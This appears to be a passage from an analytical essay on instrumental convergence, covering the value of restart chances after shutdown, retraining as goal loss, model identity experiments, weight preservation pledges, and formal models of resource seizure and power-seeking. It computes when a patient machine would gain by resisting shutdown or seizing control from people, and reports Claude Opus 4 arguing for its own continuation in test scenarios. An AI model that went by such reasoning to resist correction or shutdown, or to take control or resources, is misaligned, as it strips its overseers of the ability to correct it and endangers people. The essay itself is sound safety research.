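| Retraining | Roughly what the system could do before | The system, within its operators' limits | The new goal |
| Replacing the model with a successor | What the successor can do | The successor, within its operators' limits | The successor's goal |

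Only deleting every copy of an AI system comes close to an absorbing state, meaning one it can never leave. How much ending a single run hinders a goal depends on where the goal comes from. If a user asks an assistant to book a flight, the goal comes from the conversation, and nothing pursues it once the conversation closes. If training gave the model a goal of its own, such as getting more trees planted, closing one conversation hinders that goal very little, because thousands of other conversations continue.

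The word "retirement" is just as loose. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 of that year, without changing developers' access through its programming interface. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4o once and restored it after some paying users asked for more time.

### What a chance of restart is worth

Suppose a machine gets a reward of 0 at each step while it is off, and that at each step someone switches it back on with probability p. Let V be the value of being on and W the value of being off. After one step off, the machine is on with probability p and still off with probability 1 − p, so

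W = γ[pV + (1 − p)W].

Solving for W gives the fraction of the value that the machine keeps when it is off:

W/V = γp/(1 − γ + γp).

| Chance of restart at each step | Value kept at γ = 0.99 | Value kept at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent keeps about half the value when the average wait for someone to undo the shutdown, 1/p steps, equals 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how far ahead the agent looks. As γ approaches 1, the fraction it keeps approaches 1 for any p above zero. So a very patient agent, which has the most to lose from a permanent shutdown, loses the smallest fraction of value from one that somebody will eventually undo.

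The formula also gives the largest share of its future's value that an agent should give up to prevent a shutdown. At γ = 0.99, that share is 9 percent if the chance of restart is 10 percent, and 91 percent if the chance is 0.1 percent.

A restart at a random time is worth much more than a restart after a fixed wait equal to the average. With a 0.1 percent chance of a restart at each step, the wait averages 1,000 steps, and the machine keeps 9 percent. If it had to wait exactly 1,000 steps, it would keep almost nothing, as in the earlier example of a slow restart. The difference comes from the chance that someone restarts the machine early.

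Uncertainty about whether a machine will ever be restarted reduces how much it can expect to keep when switched off. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely: its operators restart it with a 10 percent chance at each step, or they never do. It would keep 91 percent in the first case and nothing in the second, an average of about 45 percent. If the chance of restart were known to be 5 percent at each step, the average of the two, it would keep 83 percent. Experimenters who tell a model that its shutdown is permanent are setting the chance of restart to zero.

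The formula assumes that nothing changes while the machine is off, but opportunities can expire. Suppose there is only one workbench, and the machine can hold it by staying on. At each step while the machine is off, there is a 5 percent chance that another machine takes the bench permanently. If the chance of restart is 10 percent per step, being off then keeps 61 percent of the value instead of 91 percent. If the chance of restart is 0.1 percent, being off keeps less than 2 percent. Deadlines have a similar effect. If a coffee robot has to be back on within ten steps to deliver in time, a 10 percent chance of restart at each step leaves a 35 percent chance that it misses the deadline.

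What others do while a machine is off can also preserve some of the value at stake. A machine whose goal is for theorems to be proved doesn't need to prove them itself. If mathematicians prove theorems at half the machine's rate while it is off, a 0.1 percent chance of restart preserves about 55 percent of the value, and even a permanent shutdown preserves half.

Under the formula, a restarted machine is also as well placed as one that was never switched off. In the online discussion *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a commenter suggests that developers restart old models occasionally, perhaps once a month. But if a model can serve its goal only while it is running, running it one day in thirty would give it only about 3 percent of the time it would have if it ran continuously.

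### Retraining as the loss of a goal's control

A retrained system keeps running and may have as many options as before, but retraining changes which option it will choose. Judged by the system's earlier goal, this can be worse than being switched off.

Suppose the three permanent pastimes in the room beyond the open door at the fork have rewards distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that keeps its goal chooses the best of the three, which averages 3/4. If its developers give it an unrelated goal, its choice is random with respect to the old goal and averages 1/2, the same as being switched off. If the new goal reverses the ranking, the agent chooses the worst of the three by the old goal, which averages 1/4. A capable system with the opposite goal is therefore worse for the old goal than a system that is switched off.

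With k pastimes and an unrelated new goal, the average loss is k/(k + 1) − 1/2. It is zero with one pastime, because both goals then lead to the same place, and it grows with the number of pastimes. So the number of options matters here too, although retraining removes none of them. A small correction causes a smaller loss. If developers teach a robot that aims to paint as many fences as possible not to paint over windows, it will still paint almost as many fences.

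The usual argument for goal preservation, as Gallow reports it, is that an agent whose desires change will be less likely to pursue its present ends later, and so less likely to achieve them. In Gallow's earlier example, a change of desires makes the agent choose a over b. If the agent's present desires are random and concern only which outcome it gets, it never has reason to favor the change. Half the time it already prefers a and loses nothing by changing, and the other half it prefers b and has reason to keep its present desires.

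But Gallow also gives a case in which an agent best achieves its goal by letting that goal change. The agent wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing either button makes it want only to press the other. It can keep its goal by pressing the right button forever, but then it never presses the left one. An agent may also accept retraining because the likely alternative is deletion.

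### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to cover agents with any ends. An agent that drops a goal stops pursuing it only once it no longer has that goal, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has.

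In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. This fails by the standard of her old goal, but she no longer has that goal when she declines. Southan accepted in an online discussion that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely and is usually rational. The claim is only that dropping a goal is not instrumentally irrational, which is not a prediction about what AI systems will do.

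One reply is that the agent makes its mistake on Monday, while it still has its original goal. A critic in the same discussion gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it now won't be, so she is passing up a necessary means to a goal she has at that moment.

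Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply. They agree that an agent normally shouldn't deprive itself of means it will need later, but they make an exception when the means it gives up is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal by the time it goes unachieved. The critic answers that not taking the necessary means is irrational, regardless of when the failure occurs.

The critic is right about the kind of agents the formal results describe. A reward function scores every future step by one fixed standard, so if Marian's goal gives 1 to a blue wall and 0 to any other, pressing the button is worth more on the first day. The exception also seems too broad. A deleted agent has no goals either, so the same reasoning would imply that Russell's coffee robot makes no mistake if it lets someone delete it before the coffee arrives.

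But another commenter points out that an agent could judge each future state by whatever goal it has at the time, rather than by its present goal. Such an agent has no reason to protect its present goal and would rather swap it for one that is very easy to satisfy. In Marian's case, the agent could start wanting the wall to stay its current color. Short-sighted agents may not protect their goals either. If two actions each make ten paperclips now, but one also turns the agent into a cake maker, an agent that counts only the next step is indifferent between them.

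Southan found it plausible that developers will build systems whose preferences favor their own preservation, partly because human preferences are like that. Southan pointed out that this claim is about the systems people are likely to build, and that it assumes more than a thesis about all rational agents can. Whether a trained system resists retraining therefore depends on how it values what happens after its goal changes, and that can't be inferred from the number of options it has.

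### What the loss attaches to

In a toy model, the agent is one thing in one place. A language model may be taking part in thousands of conversations when its developer withdraws it, so it isn't obvious what, if anything, ends.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) surveys the candidates for an individual that could have a mind. One is the model, the abstract function that the weights define. Another is a piece of hardware running the model, but a conversation can move from a server in New York to one in Texas, and one processor can handle many conversations at once. A "virtual instance" is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware runs it. A "thread" is a series of virtual instances that carry on the same conversation, so it can survive a change of model partway through.

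In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers ties the individual to the memory thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin tie it to the virtual instance. Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights link one step of processing to the next, which he considers too little for anything to persist. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the attention mechanism lets each step draw on the model's internal processing of earlier text. When Llama 3 70B, a medium-sized model, predicts the next word fragment after about a hundred others, it draws on 64,000 links to that earlier processing. On either the thread view or the virtual-instance view, the end of a conversation can be the end of an individual, even if the developer keeps the weights forever.

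*This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) argues that the same recognizable character may occur in different systems, and that one system may persist through a change of character. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) adds that a persona can appear continuous because the surrounding software keeps rebuilding it from stored records. Retraining could therefore end a character while the system keeps running, and a later model could continue the character of a deleted one.

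These theories are mostly about minds and who might be harmed, whereas the instrumental argument depends on whether something will keep pursuing the agent's goal equally well. If the goal is for theorems to get proved, a successor with the same goal and equal ability can replace the agent with no loss to that goal, even if the developer deletes every copy of the old weights. Stored weights preserve the model, but they don't help prove theorems unless someone runs them. Identity matters only if the goal refers to the agent itself, as in "that I prove theorems", or if the agent values its own survival for its own sake.

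How an AI system defines itself can affect which events it resists. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the weights, the current run or the goal. The statements contained no preferences or value judgments. Models trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace and delete those weights. Models trained to identify with the current run became 52 points more likely to reject ending it. Resistance to losing things the models weren't trained to identify with fell more often than it rose.

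Hao and Ho then proposed shutting the model down, deleting its parameters and giving its work to another system.

| What the model had learned to identify with | Approval when an identical copy takes over | Approval when an unrelated system takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (no added training) | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |
| The current run | 11% | 5% |

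The models that identified with their weights mostly accepted deletion as long as the same weights survived elsewhere. When asked how to configure a more capable successor, models that identified with their goal chose to make it their own continuation 44 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the untrained models. These were answers to hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and no model could act on them. They show that training on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to can change which kind of shutdown a model objects to, even when the environment in the question stays the same.

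### What developers have promised

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged that for at least as long as the company exists, it will keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that these steps went beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

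One of Anthropic's reasons was safety. In fictional test scenarios, its model Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. We would expect this if replacement is a loss because the model's goals may no longer be pursued, but the model could also have learned such objections from human writing.

The pledge makes a withdrawal reversible without making a reversal likely. In the restart formula, deletion sets p to zero, while storage leaves p up to the developer. Anthropic has not promised to run its stored models again, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. It interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, without committing to act on them.

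Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the programming interface, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has not promised the same access for other models. In its retirement interview, Opus 3 said it was at peace with retirement and hoped its "spark" would endure in some form in future models. Anthropic cautions that an interview's context can bias such answers.

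A developer can also reverse retraining if it has kept the old weights. But Anthropic's pledge covers only models it has released or used significantly. A version that existed briefly during training, before developers corrected its behavior, may not meet either condition, so retraining may permanently remove its goal.

It is doubtful that storing a model's weights would reassure it if it cares about its own survival. The essay *Model weight preservation* compares this to keeping a person's DNA to create people with the same genes later. Those people might live well, but the original person would not survive as any of them. Weights encode much more of a model's psychology than DNA does of a person's, but the essay argues that someone who dies would not survive even if an exact psychological double existed in a distant galaxy. An AI system could reason the same way and conclude that stored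 weights would not help it survive. This objection does not apply to an agent that cares only about its goal in the world, since a later run of the same weights would serve that goal whether or not it was the same individual.

Keeping weights also has risks, because someone could steal them or an AI system could smuggle them out. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström imagines a company discovering that a model it has already deployed has extremely dangerous abilities, for example in building biological weapons. Häggström argues that Anthropic should then break its commitment to keep the weights. If developers follow that advice, the models they consider most dangerous will be the least likely to be restarted, so they will have the most to lose from a shutdown.

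## Resources, irreversible change and trade-offs in the physical world

An agent that is short of resources usually still has some choices, unlike one that has been permanently shut down. A robot with half a charge can still do much of what it could do with a full battery, and it can often recharge. So a layout that favors survival doesn't automatically favor gathering resources. It does so only if the resources let the agent reach something it otherwise couldn't, and if that gain exceeds what the agent gives up to get them.

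### A universe divided into regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent that can gather resources in one place and use them in another. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent divides a shared pool of resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources in a region determine which actions are available there, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. A resource can be anything that makes more actions available, including a machine or a technique. Regions affect each other only through the shared pool. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and picks the strategy with the highest total.

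An agent is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's states equally, but it may still act there to get resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action in a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything the agent puts in and at some point produces something more. They have in mind projects that pay for themselves, such as solar panels. They prove three results:

- If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that some best strategy leaves idle, then at least one best strategy takes resources from the region.
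- If those resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, every best strategy takes resources from the region.
- If the agent does care about the region, every best strategy still takes resources from it when the improvement elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to the agent.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates this with a "Bit Universe", where each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which gives it one unit of energy and leaves the bit permanently disordered. It can spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Its goal is to maximize the number of 1s, weighted by region.

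Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. The agent's own region has weight 1 and contains only 0s. People live in the other, which has weight w and contains only 1s. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it can burn two of its own bits and use the energy to turn the other two into 1s, a gain of 2. If it burns all four of the people's bits, it can turn all four of its own into 1s, gaining 4 but losing 4w. Burning the people's bits is therefore better for the agent when 4 − 4w is greater than 2, or when w is below 1/2.

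If the weights of both regions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, stripping is best for only a quarter of goals. But for the other three quarters, the people's region survives only because the agent already likes it as it is. Suppose the people prefer the pattern 0101. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that, whatever weight the agent gives this region, it will leave at most one 0 and burn the rest or set them to 1. They conclude that a powerful agent whose values are independent of human values would probably not leave people's surroundings as people want them.

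The model makes gathering resources unusually easy. The agent acts in every region at once, so taking resources from one never keeps it from acting in another. Only the final state matters, so the agent loses nothing by waiting. It can store resources without using any up, and nobody in the people's region can resist, because what happens there depends only on the agent's actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real regions are not independent and that their agent stands outside its environment. They also say the model covers rivals only if the agent can predict how its actions will turn out in regions where rivals live.

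The result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent can act everywhere at once. Suppose instead that it can take only one action per step and has four steps. It must burn one bit before each change to another, so it can make only two changes, and its own region supplies enough energy for both. Stripping the people's region would then gain the agent nothing and lose it 2w. With eight steps, the agent has time to use the extra energy, so the original calculation applies again.

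Thorstad objects that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, who could give the people's region a large weight. The agent would then prefer to move resources into that region. In the example above, any weight over 1/2 protects a region full of 1s. But a large weight doesn't protect the pattern 0101, so the designers would also have to get the agent to value what people value. Thorstad also suggests limiting how much value the agent can gain. If its own region were worth no more than 2, however many 1s it contained, the agent would have no reason to take anything from the people.

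Benson-Tilsen and Soares dispute the argument that powerful machines would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant elsewhere. An agent could take both, they reply, so the argument has to show that gathering Earth's resources would use up more than it gained. They cite figures of about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day for each square meter of land, and about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in the living matter on an average square meter. Burning that matter would therefore yield only as much energy as about ten days of sunlight, so the land is worth more in the long run because it keeps receiving sunlight. The reply is convincing for an agent that can act everywhere at once. An agent with limited capacity would start with the resources that are easiest to gather, but for a machine built on Earth those would probably be on Earth.

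### Two agents in a maze

An agent's gathering of resources matters most to others when they need the same resources. In a research project that Turner mentored, Stavrianos noted that it wasn't clear how to formalize the intuition that most sufficiently advanced agents will fight over resources. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) computed POWER numerically for two agents in a small maze.

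The maze has 31 open cells on a 7×7 grid, and an agent can stay where it is or move to a neighboring cell. When an agent is alone in the maze, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best position depends on how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions, which have the most neighboring cells, and lowest at dead ends. At γ = 0.99, POWER is highest near the center of the maze, because no cell is far away from there.

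In the experiments with two agents, H stands for a human and A for a powerful AI. H learns the best policy for each of many reward functions while A moves at random. H's policies then stay fixed while A learns the best response to each one for its own reward functions. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior seems fixed by comparison. The two agents' rewards are statistically independent.

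In an example the researchers highlight, with γ = 0.1, H is in the same cell both times, but its POWER is 0.680 when A is in a corridor and 0.653 when A is at a junction. A's POWER hardly depends on where H is. The table shows the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all possible pairs of positions.

| How far ahead both agents look | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
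|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so positions with high POWER for one agent tend to have low POWER for the other. When the agents can't share a cell, the conflict becomes weaker for short-sighted agents and stronger for far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents get in each other's way when they are close together, so both are better off apart. A far-sighted A can trap H in a dead-end corridor, and A's POWER is highest in positions where it will soon be able to do so. This advantage appears fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

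Much of this conflict comes from how the researchers assigned rewards. Each agent gets a separate random reward for every pair of positions, so H cares where A is, and A cares where H is. If each agent cared only about its own cell and the two could share cells, H's POWER wouldn't depend on A's position. A's gain from trapping H also depends largely on these rewards, since an agent that cares only about its own cell gains little from controlling the other agent's. H is at a further disadvantage because it never learns to respond to an opponent with goals.

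The maze also contains nothing to collect, so the experiments provide evidence about competition over position, not hoarding. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their findings as existence proofs based on a few examples. In an earlier experiment on a 3×3 grid, they gave the agents identical rewards some of the time and independent rewards otherwise. The correlation in POWER was about −0.5 with fully independent rewards but rose to zero once the correlation between the rewards reached about 0.2.

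### Distant goals and shared levers

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth suggested why agents with unrelated goals might compete even if they don't care about each other. An MDP treats the whole state of the world as a single object, so it can't be used to explain what makes something a resource. Wentworth proposed looking at how parts of the world influence each other. In a real-time strategy game, players can build, move and destroy units, so the position of any one unit has little effect on the game much later. The amount each player has of a few resources has a more lasting effect. More generally, an agent can change many things nearby, but only a few of them affect anything far away. Agents with different distant goals will therefore compete to control the same few things nearby.

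If an island has only one harbor, residents who want to send medicine, statues or letters abroad all need it, whatever the destination, but a resident who only wants to rearrange a garden doesn't.

This suggestion would explain why energy and money are useful for so many goals while the arrangement of pebbles on a beach is not. It also makes the incentive depend on a fact about the environment that doesn't change when someone divides outcomes more finely. But Wentworth offered it as an intuition, without a proof, and it applies only to agents that care about distant things. Turner largely agreed, but pointed out that some goals give an agent no reason to care about the shared levers. If we count every possible goal in a large world, most will concern something far away, but the tasks that people give machines may be much more local.

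### Choices that power can't rank

Resources are worth having when an agent gives up nothing to get them, but acquiring them usually closes off other possibilities. To predict what an agent with unknown goals would do, we would need to know which position gives it more power overall. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions can reliably predict the agent's choices.

The proof uses the two positions from the earlier comparison of easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents. Suppose a robot can spend its budget on either a guard, which lets it rule out any one outcome, or a tool, which lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. As before, a robot satisfied with every outcome except one prefers the guard, and a robot satisfied with only one outcome prefers the tool.

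No ranking of every position by power can guarantee that agents with unknown goals are always at least as likely to choose one position as another ranked level with it or lower. If the ranking puts the guard above or level with the tool, suppose almost all the agents have goals that only one outcome satisfies. Nearly all of them will choose the tool. If it puts the tool above or level with the guard, suppose almost all the agents have goals that every outcome except one satisfies. Nearly all of them will choose the guard. Both distributions of goals treat all outcomes alike, and giving every other kind of goal a tiny probability meets Tarsney's remaining conditions for a random agent.

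This also rules out some natural numerical measures. One such measure takes every set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent can give to that set, and averages the results. It would rank the guard and the tool, but we couldn't use the ranking to predict which one an agent is likely to choose unless we knew something about how agents' goals vary. The same difficulty arises when one plan yields more electricity and another more computers.

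The difficulty largely disappears for an agent close to absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes everything that the guard, the tool or any other position offers, so it is at least as good as any of them for every goal. Small changes in the available probabilities change an agent's expected utility only slightly, so nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of such power than about agents in a world with many powerful actors.

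Trying to seize near-absolute power may not be worth the risk of failure. Suppose each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and an agent can already choose freely among three outcomes. If it tries to seize power, it succeeds with probability s and gets an outcome worth almost 1. If it fails, it gets 0. The gamble is better only if all three existing outcomes are worth less than s, which is true for a fraction s³ of goals. That is 12.5 percent of goals if the chance of success is 50 percent, and 73 percent if it is 90 percent. If the agent could get only one outcome without the gamble, the shares would be 50 and 90 percent, so agents with little to lose have much more reason to try.

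### What gathering resources costs

Gathering resources takes time. Suppose a robot can attempt its task now with a 90 percent chance of success, or first spend ten steps collecting equipment to raise the chance to 99 percent. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step, the delay multiplies the value of success by about 0.904. Waiting is then worth about 0.895, compared with 0.9 for starting now, so the robot should start at once. At γ = 0.999, waiting is worth about 0.98, and the robot should collect the equipment first. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' conjecture that resource gathering is typical of very patient agents.

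For many goals, each addition to a stockpile is also worth less than the one before. If the reward for each ending is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose among nine endings gets 0.9 on average. If more resources double the number of endings to 18, the average rises to about 0.947. Doubling from 99 endings to 198 adds only 0.005. Losing the nine endings and getting a single "off" outcome lowers the average by 0.4. On this measure, an agent with many options has a much stronger reason to avoid losing them all than to get more. But if the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, twice as much metal may be twice as good, so the incentive to gather need not fade.

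Taking resources from people can also directly close off options for an agent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* reports Gallow's point that disempowering humans might leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. A machine alone on Earth couldn't play chess against a person, trade, collaborate or learn what people would have invented. But an agent that gains the ability to remove people has an additional option, and it keeps the options that involve people until it uses that ability. So a reason to keep options open counts against human extinction but may still favor taking control.

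### From avoiding shutdown to seizing resources

Turner and colleagues prove results about avoiding terminal states, then conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad objects that this conjecture is a different premise from the one they proved. Arguments that AI threatens humanity's survival need to show that many agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, and an agent can resist shutdown without wanting that much power. Similarly, most people want a salary, but far fewer would rob a bank, and very few try to rule the world.

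Thorstad considers two arguments that could connect the theorems to seizing resources. The first is that keeping options open requires as many resources as possible, partly so that people can't use them to interfere. He answers that agents might value open options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that an agent that seeks POWER is already seeking power in the dangerous sense. But POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that an agent could seek it to save the whales.

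The strongest reply is that resisting shutdown can require large-scale control. As long as people have computers, weapons and power stations, they may find a way to switch the agent off. The agent can reduce this risk by taking those things away. Thorstad grants that the argument would work if agents believed they had to disempower humanity completely to prevent shutdown.

How much an agent should risk for this security depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose a machine earns 1 at each step while it runs and nothing after shutdown, which is permanent. If the chance of shutdown is p after each step, its future is worth

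1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With p = 0.001 and γ = 0.9999, this is about 909. If nobody could ever switch the machine off, its future would be worth 10,000. If a failed attempt to take control is worth nothing, the machine should try whenever its chance of success is above about 9 percent. At γ = 0.9, its future is worth about 9.9 if it can be switched off and 10 if it can't, so it should try only if its chance of success is above 99 percent.

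An incentive to avoid shutdown can therefore lead to an incentive to seize control, which can be strong for a patient machine. But the calculation assumes a machine that values only its own running time, faces a permanent shutdown and gives no weight to what happens to people. It also assumes that success removes every risk and that no safer means, such as moving to a distant location or reaching an agreement, would do nearly as well. None of this follows from the theorems about terminal states, so Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish the conjecture by themselves.

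### Scarcity, decay, trade and repair

Several physical facts make resources more like survival. Scarcity is the most basic, since an agent has no reason to gather energy when it already has more than it can use. Scarcity leads to conflict when resources are rivalrous, meaning that one agent's use prevents another's. If two machines need the same fuel, for example, only one can burn it. Tarsney notes that power need not be rivalrous. If several friends order a pizza together and each would accept anyone else's suggestion, each has the power to decide the toppings. But when agents want different things and none will defer, one agent can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it.

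An agent can lose options by doing nothing, because resources decay. If a store of spare parts loses 5 percent of its contents every year, half of it is gone in about 14 years. This gives the agent a reason to secure a steady supply, though not necessarily an ever-growing one. Irreversible use gives it a reason to act early. In the Bit Universe, nobody can restore a burned bit. In the real world, an agent that waits cannot recover the sunlight it failed to capture or the fuel that someone else burned. Destruction makes the losses larger, since a fire can ruin in an hour a factory that took years to build.

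Trade weakens the incentive to seize resources because people are often worth more as partners. Suppose a machine can either take 100 units of energy by force, after which people stop producing any, or trade for 5 units at every step. At γ = 0.99, trade is worth 500 units, so the machine should keep trading. At γ = 0.9, trade is worth only 50, so the machine should take the 100. Patience favors cooperation in this case, although it favored taking control in the shutdown example. But suppose the machine could produce 8 units per step by itself after a successful seizure, and that an attempt succeeds 80 percent of the time and otherwise leaves it with nothing. At γ = 0.99, seizure would then be worth 0.8 × (100 + 800) = 720 units, more than trade. In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, too, the agent trades only as long as it can't get more by other means.

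Redundancy reduces the value of any single resource. If ten power stations can each supply a machine's needs, losing one or capturing a second doesn't change the machine's options. The machine still has a reason to care about anything that could disable all ten at once.

Many losses of resources are also reversible. Suppose a machine lends out its computers and can recall them in ten steps. At γ = 0.99 and with rewards that are never negative, lending them reduces the value of its future by less than 10 percent, because it can always wait ten steps and then carry on as before. Most shortages resemble the version of the fork in which the doors work both ways. But if a shortage stops the machine and nobody restarts it, the shortage closes off as many options as a permanent shutdown.

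## What the environment explains and what the agent must supply

Scarcity, decay and permanent shutdown are facts about the world, whatever an agent wants. Some writers on AI safety say that convergent incentives are also facts about the world, because they depend on which plans work, and that we can predict them without knowing anything about the psychology of AI. Turner, who led the work on the main theorems about unequal options, now argues that this is a mistake, because a prediction also needs a claim about how the agent selects plans.

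### Counting plans instead of goals

Rob Bensinger argues for looking at plans in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. He considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with more weight on shorter ones. We know only that the plan would achieve something extremely ambitious, such as building software that reproduces a human brain and runs fast. Bensinger expects that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

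One reason is that such a hard task usually requires knowledge and technology that can do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats. People are both a resource and a threat, since their bodies and food contain useful matter and they could build a rival machine. Bensinger concludes that the danger is "in the task itself", not in some special feature of agents.

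Bensinger holds one very hard goal fixed and counts the plans that achieve it, whereas the argument at the fork is about how many goals favor each door when the options are fixed. Turner calls Bensinger's claim "success-conditioned convergence" to distinguish it from instrumental convergence. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, most goals might give an agent no reason to harm people, even if most plans for one extreme goal would harm them.

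### Turner's argument

Turner uses "psychology" broadly, for anything that affects how a system computes its next action, including its goals, its rules of thumb and its method of search. The argument has five steps:

1. The environment determines which results are possible and what they cost. In a hallway with a one-way door to apples at one end and a one-way door to bananas at the other, nobody can get both, however they think.
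2. More than one plan usually remains possible, and what happens depends on which one the agent selects.
3. Any prediction therefore assumes a selection rule, even if nobody states it. People who locate the danger in the task are assuming that the agent takes the plan most likely to succeed.
4. An agent with a different rule can face the same plans and choose differently. If it correctly rejects every harmful plan, it does no harm but succeeds less often.
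5. Drawing plans at random doesn't avoid the problem, because a random draw is also a selection rule.

Turner calls the chance of success that an agent gives up by avoiding harm the "alignment tax". The environment determines how large this loss is, but whether the agent accepts it depends on the agent's psychology. Suppose a harmful plan works 99 percent of the time and the best harmless plan works 90 percent of the time. An agent that cares only about success chooses the harmful plan, but one that considers the harm as bad as losing a tenth of the value of success chooses the harmless plan, since 0.99 − 0.1 is less than 0.9.

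In one extreme case, every successful plan is harmful, so the environment alone explains why an agent that succeeds does harm. In the other, harmless plans work just as well and are easy to find, so only the agent's selection rule can explain why it chose a harmful one.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that a prediction needs some assumption about how the agent selects plans. The number of harmful plans can still matter a great deal. Suppose 990 of 1,000 successful plans are harmful, and an agent draws plans at random until one passes a safety check. The check passes every harmless plan and one in ten harmful ones. Then 99 harmful plans and 10 harmless ones can pass, so the agent picks a harmful one about 91 percent of the time. If the check passes only one in 1,000 harmful plans, the figure falls to about 9 percent. The environment therefore determines how accurate the check, which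 is part of the agent's psychology, has to be.

### Replies to Turner

In the online discussion of Turner's argument, one commenter compared the count of plans to an explanation in physics. Two equal containers of gas are connected by an open sliding door. Someone who closes the door will not trap more than 55 percent of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements are that uneven. In principle, a device could track the particles and work the door fast enough to let them through in only one direction, but the explanation still holds for an ordinary person closing the door.

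The commenter suggested that the same might be true of AI. If most programs that lead to a brain-copying machine also kill everyone, that could be a good first explanation of why a particular AI system would kill everyone, even though safer ways of selecting programs are possible. The commenter took no firm position on whether it is the right explanation. Turner replied that, whatever most programs do, it's wrong to blame the set of programs rather than the way people generate them.

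Counting arrangements of gas works because collisions scatter the particles without regard to which side they end up on, so giving every arrangement equal weight describes how arrangements come about. A count of plans needs similar support. MIRI offers some in a separate claim that current machine learning is on track to produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans. This claim is about how AI systems come to select plans, which is what Turner says the argument requires.

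Someone replying in another discussion accepts that people build agents that generate plans rather than drawing plans directly, but adds that the environment influences which agents they get. If harmful plans succeed more often, and developers keep the agents that succeed, they may end up with agents that choose harmful plans. Turner allows for a similar conjecture, that optimizing hard for success will by default produce a psychology that selects dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. The disagreement is then about what developers' methods produce, which can't be settled by counting plans alone.

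### Procedures that follow a change of target

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) identify a large class of selection rules that favor more options. The earlier theorems assumed an optimal agent, but here it is enough that changing a parameter, such as the agent's utility function, can redirect its choices.

A simplified Pac-Man game has three final outcomes: immediate death to a ghost, a cherry and an apple. A decision procedure takes a parameter and gives the probability of choosing each outcome. The procedure is "retargetable" from death to survival if some swap within the parameter turns every setting that makes it favor death into one that makes it favor survival. If there are n such swaps and no two of them ever produce the same setting, at least n times as many settings make the procedure favor survival as make it favor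 death.

Suppose the parameter is a utility function that gives the three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. As in the earlier count over the orbit of a goal, an agent that maximizes utility chooses death in two of the six possible orders and survival in the other four.

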